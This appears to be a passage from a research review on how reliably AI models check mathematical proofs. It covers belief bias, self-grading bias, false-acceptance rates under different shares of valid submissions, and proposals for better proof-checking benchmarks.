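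Many errors recur when a system checks the same proof again. In Sun's test of strict step-by-step checking, the simpler checkers accepted certain invalid proofs and objected to certain valid ones in every trial. Ospanov and colleagues found that when the model had a reference solution and marking scheme, a majority vote over 16 verdicts improved agreement with the experts by only about 5% over a single verdict. However, they had set the models to choose words almost deterministically, so the verdicts had little room to differ.

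A model may do better if it uses the extra computation for something other than voting. Ospanov and colleagues also had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge how fair those grades were. With sixteen rounds of judging, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for sixteen votes. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it doesn't yet work for new theorems.

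Changing a model's instructions can also reveal errors that it would otherwise miss. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to develop 12 prompts for gpt-oss-120b. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the right error, but with the strictest prompt alone it found the right error in only 108. Another model had identified most of the errors used as the answer key, and the researchers had tuned the prompts on these same proofs. Some prompts also led the model to reject more than a third of valid proofs. Even so, the model evidently had the mathematical ability to find many errors that it would have missed with one prompt. Its mistakes depend on where it looks as well as on how many inferences it can make.

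### Errors that neither model predicts

Under both models, a checker never accepts a false step. In the error analysis by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs, 74 of which had reasoning errors. This category includes false statements and faulty calculations, which a sound checker would reject. It also includes circular arguments and unjustified leaps, which an omniscient checker would accept if every line were true, so we cannot count all 74 as evidence against the omniscient model.

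Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions that their best grader had often marked too high or too low. The grader sometimes treated a fatal error as a minor lack of justification. For example, when a proof solved a simpler problem that did not imply the original, the grader took off marks as if a few more lines could repair it. It also rewarded sophisticated methods even when the central claims were false. In other cases it was too harsh and required justification for very small steps. It was too lenient about as often as it was too strict, so adjusting one threshold would not correct both errors.

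Naik and colleagues found that checkers sometimes invent the justification that a proof lacks. In one example, a proof left out part of a case analysis, and gpt-oss-120b supplied its own argument and accepted the proof. A bounded checker with a large enough budget would fill such a gap with a correct argument, but a checker that accepts a proof based on a wrong one isn't sound. In both cases, the checker has failed to judge what the author wrote.

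One of the prompts uses this habit to find errors. The model has to repair the proof, and reject it if it needs any repairs. With this prompt, the model could easily reject a proof for leaving out an obvious step, since adding the step would also count as a repair.

Checkers can also be influenced by whether the conclusion is believable. Consider this syllogism, an argument with two premises:

- All birds are animals.
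- Some animals can fly.
- Therefore, some birds can fly.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the flying animals might all have been bats. People often accept arguments like this. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier studies that found the same tendency in language models. In one of them, models chose plausible conclusions over implausible ones whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises.

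*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measures belief bias in 14 models. It compares their results on syllogisms whose validity and believability agree with their results on syllogisms that are valid but unbelievable, or invalid but believable.

| Model | Correct when they agree | Correct when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
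| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, but the best models showed almost no bias. Llama 3.2 3B did worse than guessing when validity and believability conflicted. All these arguments are short, so a limit on the number of steps does not explain why the conclusion's plausibility matters.

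Good results on syllogisms may not carry over to proofs. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no bias toward plausible conclusions in syllogisms, but gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family, accepted 61% of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Almost everything in a proof of a true theorem looks plausible, and only one of its many steps may be wrong. Researchers could test whether models that show little bias on syllogisms also show little when checking proofs several pages long.

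Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that AI models often wrote proofs with errors that the same models would reject when shown the faulty inference alone. A formal model of bounded reasoning with fixed rules and a fixed number of steps can't describe this behaviour, because it treats each inference as either within reach or not. It would need a budget that the checker divides among many tasks, leaving less for any one line of a long proof. However, the finding concerns errors made in writing proofs, and an AI model may divide its attention differently when reading a finished one.

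A checker's accuracy can also depend on who wrote the proof. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when grading with a marking scheme and reference solution, gave its own solutions an average of 1.42 points too many and o3's solutions slightly too few. DeepSeek-R1 also overrated its own solutions, but o3 did not. A model may miss its own mistakes because it would make the same inferences again. If so, it would be a poor judge of its own proofs even if its error rates on other authors' proofs were low.

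### How often an accepted proof is correct

Someone who uses a checker usually wants to know how likely an accepted proof is to be correct. That likelihood depends on the checker's error rates and on the share of correct proofs among those it receives.

Suppose that GPT-5.5-xhigh checks 1,000 proofs with the error rates from *AdvancedMathBench*, and that 100 of the proofs are valid. It accepts about 79 of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the 900 invalid ones, or about 240. Only 25% of the 319 proofs it accepts are therefore valid. If half of the 1,000 proofs had been valid, 75% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

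| Share of valid proofs submitted | Accepted by GPT-5.5-xhigh and valid | Accepted by Claude Opus 4.8 and valid | Rejected by GPT-5.5-xhigh but valid | Rejected by Claude Opus 4.8 but valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 61% | 22% | 9% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% | 72% | 46% |

The percentages in the second and third columns are shares of accepted proofs, and those in the last two are shares of rejected proofs. A rejection by GPT-5.5-xhigh is nearly always right if most of the submitted proofs are bad, but usually wrong if 90% of them are good. In the second case, someone should check the objection before asking the author for changes.

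If only a tenth of submitted proofs are valid, a checker that accepts 78.9% of valid proofs must accept fewer than one in 200 invalid ones for an accepted proof to be 95% likely to be valid. Pessimistic checking, which accepts a proof only if every pass accepts it, helps only to the extent that the passes find different errors.

These calculations may be too pessimistic for an ordinary batch because they use error rates from deliberately difficult proofs, but they may be too optimistic if authors can choose what to submit. Suppose an author has only invalid proofs of a theorem, each with a 26.7% chance of being accepted. If the chances are independent, at least one of four proofs will be accepted with probability 1 − 0.733⁴, or about 71%. A system that writes proofs until one is accepted will therefore produce many false acceptances, even if the checker's error rate on a single proof looks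 tolerable.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) is a benchmark of research-level theorems in theoretical computer science that measures success mainly by AI verdicts. GPT-5.5 judges each proof three times, and the proof passes if at least two verdicts are favourable. One of the benchmark's scores counts a theorem as proved if any of several independent attempts passes, which gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong proof. One of the benchmark's creators reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but if only 74% of accepted proofs were correct, a sample of ten would still all be correct about 5% of the time.

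### How to design a more informative test

These results suggest several improvements to proof-checking tests. The designs below are inferences from the evidence, except where a benchmark already uses them.

A test should record separately whether the earlier lines entail a step and whether the author has shown it. A formal proof of any length can establish entailment, but people who know the intended readers have to judge whether the step has been shown. The checker should also answer both questions, so that we could tell whether it rejected variant A because it couldn't work out why 8 divides 4k(k + 1) or because it judged that the author should have explained it. Variant B should get "yes" for entailed and "no" for shown. A checker that is unsure about entailment should be able to report that, since "invalid" would be too strong a verdict.

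The test should also state who the proof is for, because mathematicians disagree about which gaps are acceptable. A marking scheme supplies part of this information. In *AdvancedMathBench*, the instructions for writing proofs allowed models to rely on any result famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, but not to skip computation steps. The checkers' instructions gave no such rule. A better test would give the same rule to proof writers, checkers and experts. It could also present one proof for two audiences, such as first-year students and number theorists, with a separate label for each. A checker that gave the same verdict in both cases would be ignoring the audience.

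Researchers could measure the effect of gap width by deleting more and more lines from a correct proof. The theorem about odd numbers gives a small example.

| Version | Lines left after the definition of k | Lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1); k(k + 1) is even; 8 divides n² − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1); 8 divides n² − 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 divides n² − 1 | 2 |

An omniscient checker accepts all three versions. A bounded checker accepts only those with gaps within its limit. A good checker for an examiner should accept only those with missing lines that the declared readers could be expected to supply. Current models could probably fill every gap in this example, so a real test would need longer proofs.

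The researchers should repeat the test with several reasoning budgets. If the checker accepts wider gaps when it has a larger budget, it was probably limited by its ability to fill them. If it always rejects the proof after the same deletion, it is more likely to be applying a standard for how much detail a proof needs. Deleting lines also shortens the proof, so some versions should lose only redundant remarks, to show whether length alone affects the verdict. Others should contain a real error, to show whether the checker misses errors more often as the gaps widen.

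A test should include true theorems presented without a real proof, like variant B. Some should be famous and others obscure, and each should have a false counterpart that looks similar. A checker that accepts the true statements and rejects the false ones is judging the theorem instead of the proof. Proofs in which a bad inference reaches a true conclusion would also be useful, such as the student's inference that 8 divides n² − 1 because 4 does.

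A 2026 competition on syllogisms is a precedent for this. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the competition's 960 arguments, which are balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. The score divides a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures how much believability affects its verdicts, so a system can't get a high score by judging arguments on believability. Proofs can't be balanced in quite the same way, because a valid argument from true premises never has a false conclusion. To include valid arguments with false conclusions, researchers would have to give the checker a false premise and ask only what follows from it. Variant C's false conclusion could serve as such a premise.

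Results are hard to compare unless researchers report how many tokens and passes the checker was allowed, and whether it had a reference solution, web search or other tools. A label such as "high" reasoning effort is not enough, since it may mean different amounts of computation for different models. Testing at several computation budgets would also show whether more computation makes the checker more accurate or only makes its verdicts more consistent.

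Finally, a test should grade the checker's reasons. Kong and colleagues use another model to compare each objection with the experts' notes, and this model agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. A checker gets full credit for finding all the relevant errors, 0.75 for finding the main one but missing others or adding a few false objections, and 0.5 for a correct rejection with a poor explanation. Under this scoring, GPT-5.5-xhigh's result on invalid proofs falls from 73.3 to 55.1, so its correct rejections received about 0.75 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs but usually gave good reasons, so its result falls only from 37.9 to 35.0, an average of 0.92 per correct rejection.

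This scoring still gives too much credit to a checker that rejects a proof for the wrong reason, and it gives full credit for accepting a correct proof, however the checker filled the gaps. A stricter test could require the checker to write out the missing lines before it accepts a step. An expert or a proof assistant could then check those lines, and whether the author should have included them would depend on the proof's declared audience.

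A test of a proof checker needs many invalid proofs if the checker will be used where most submissions are wrong. A checker that rejects all 600 independent invalid proofs in a test could still have a true false-acceptance rate of about one in 200.
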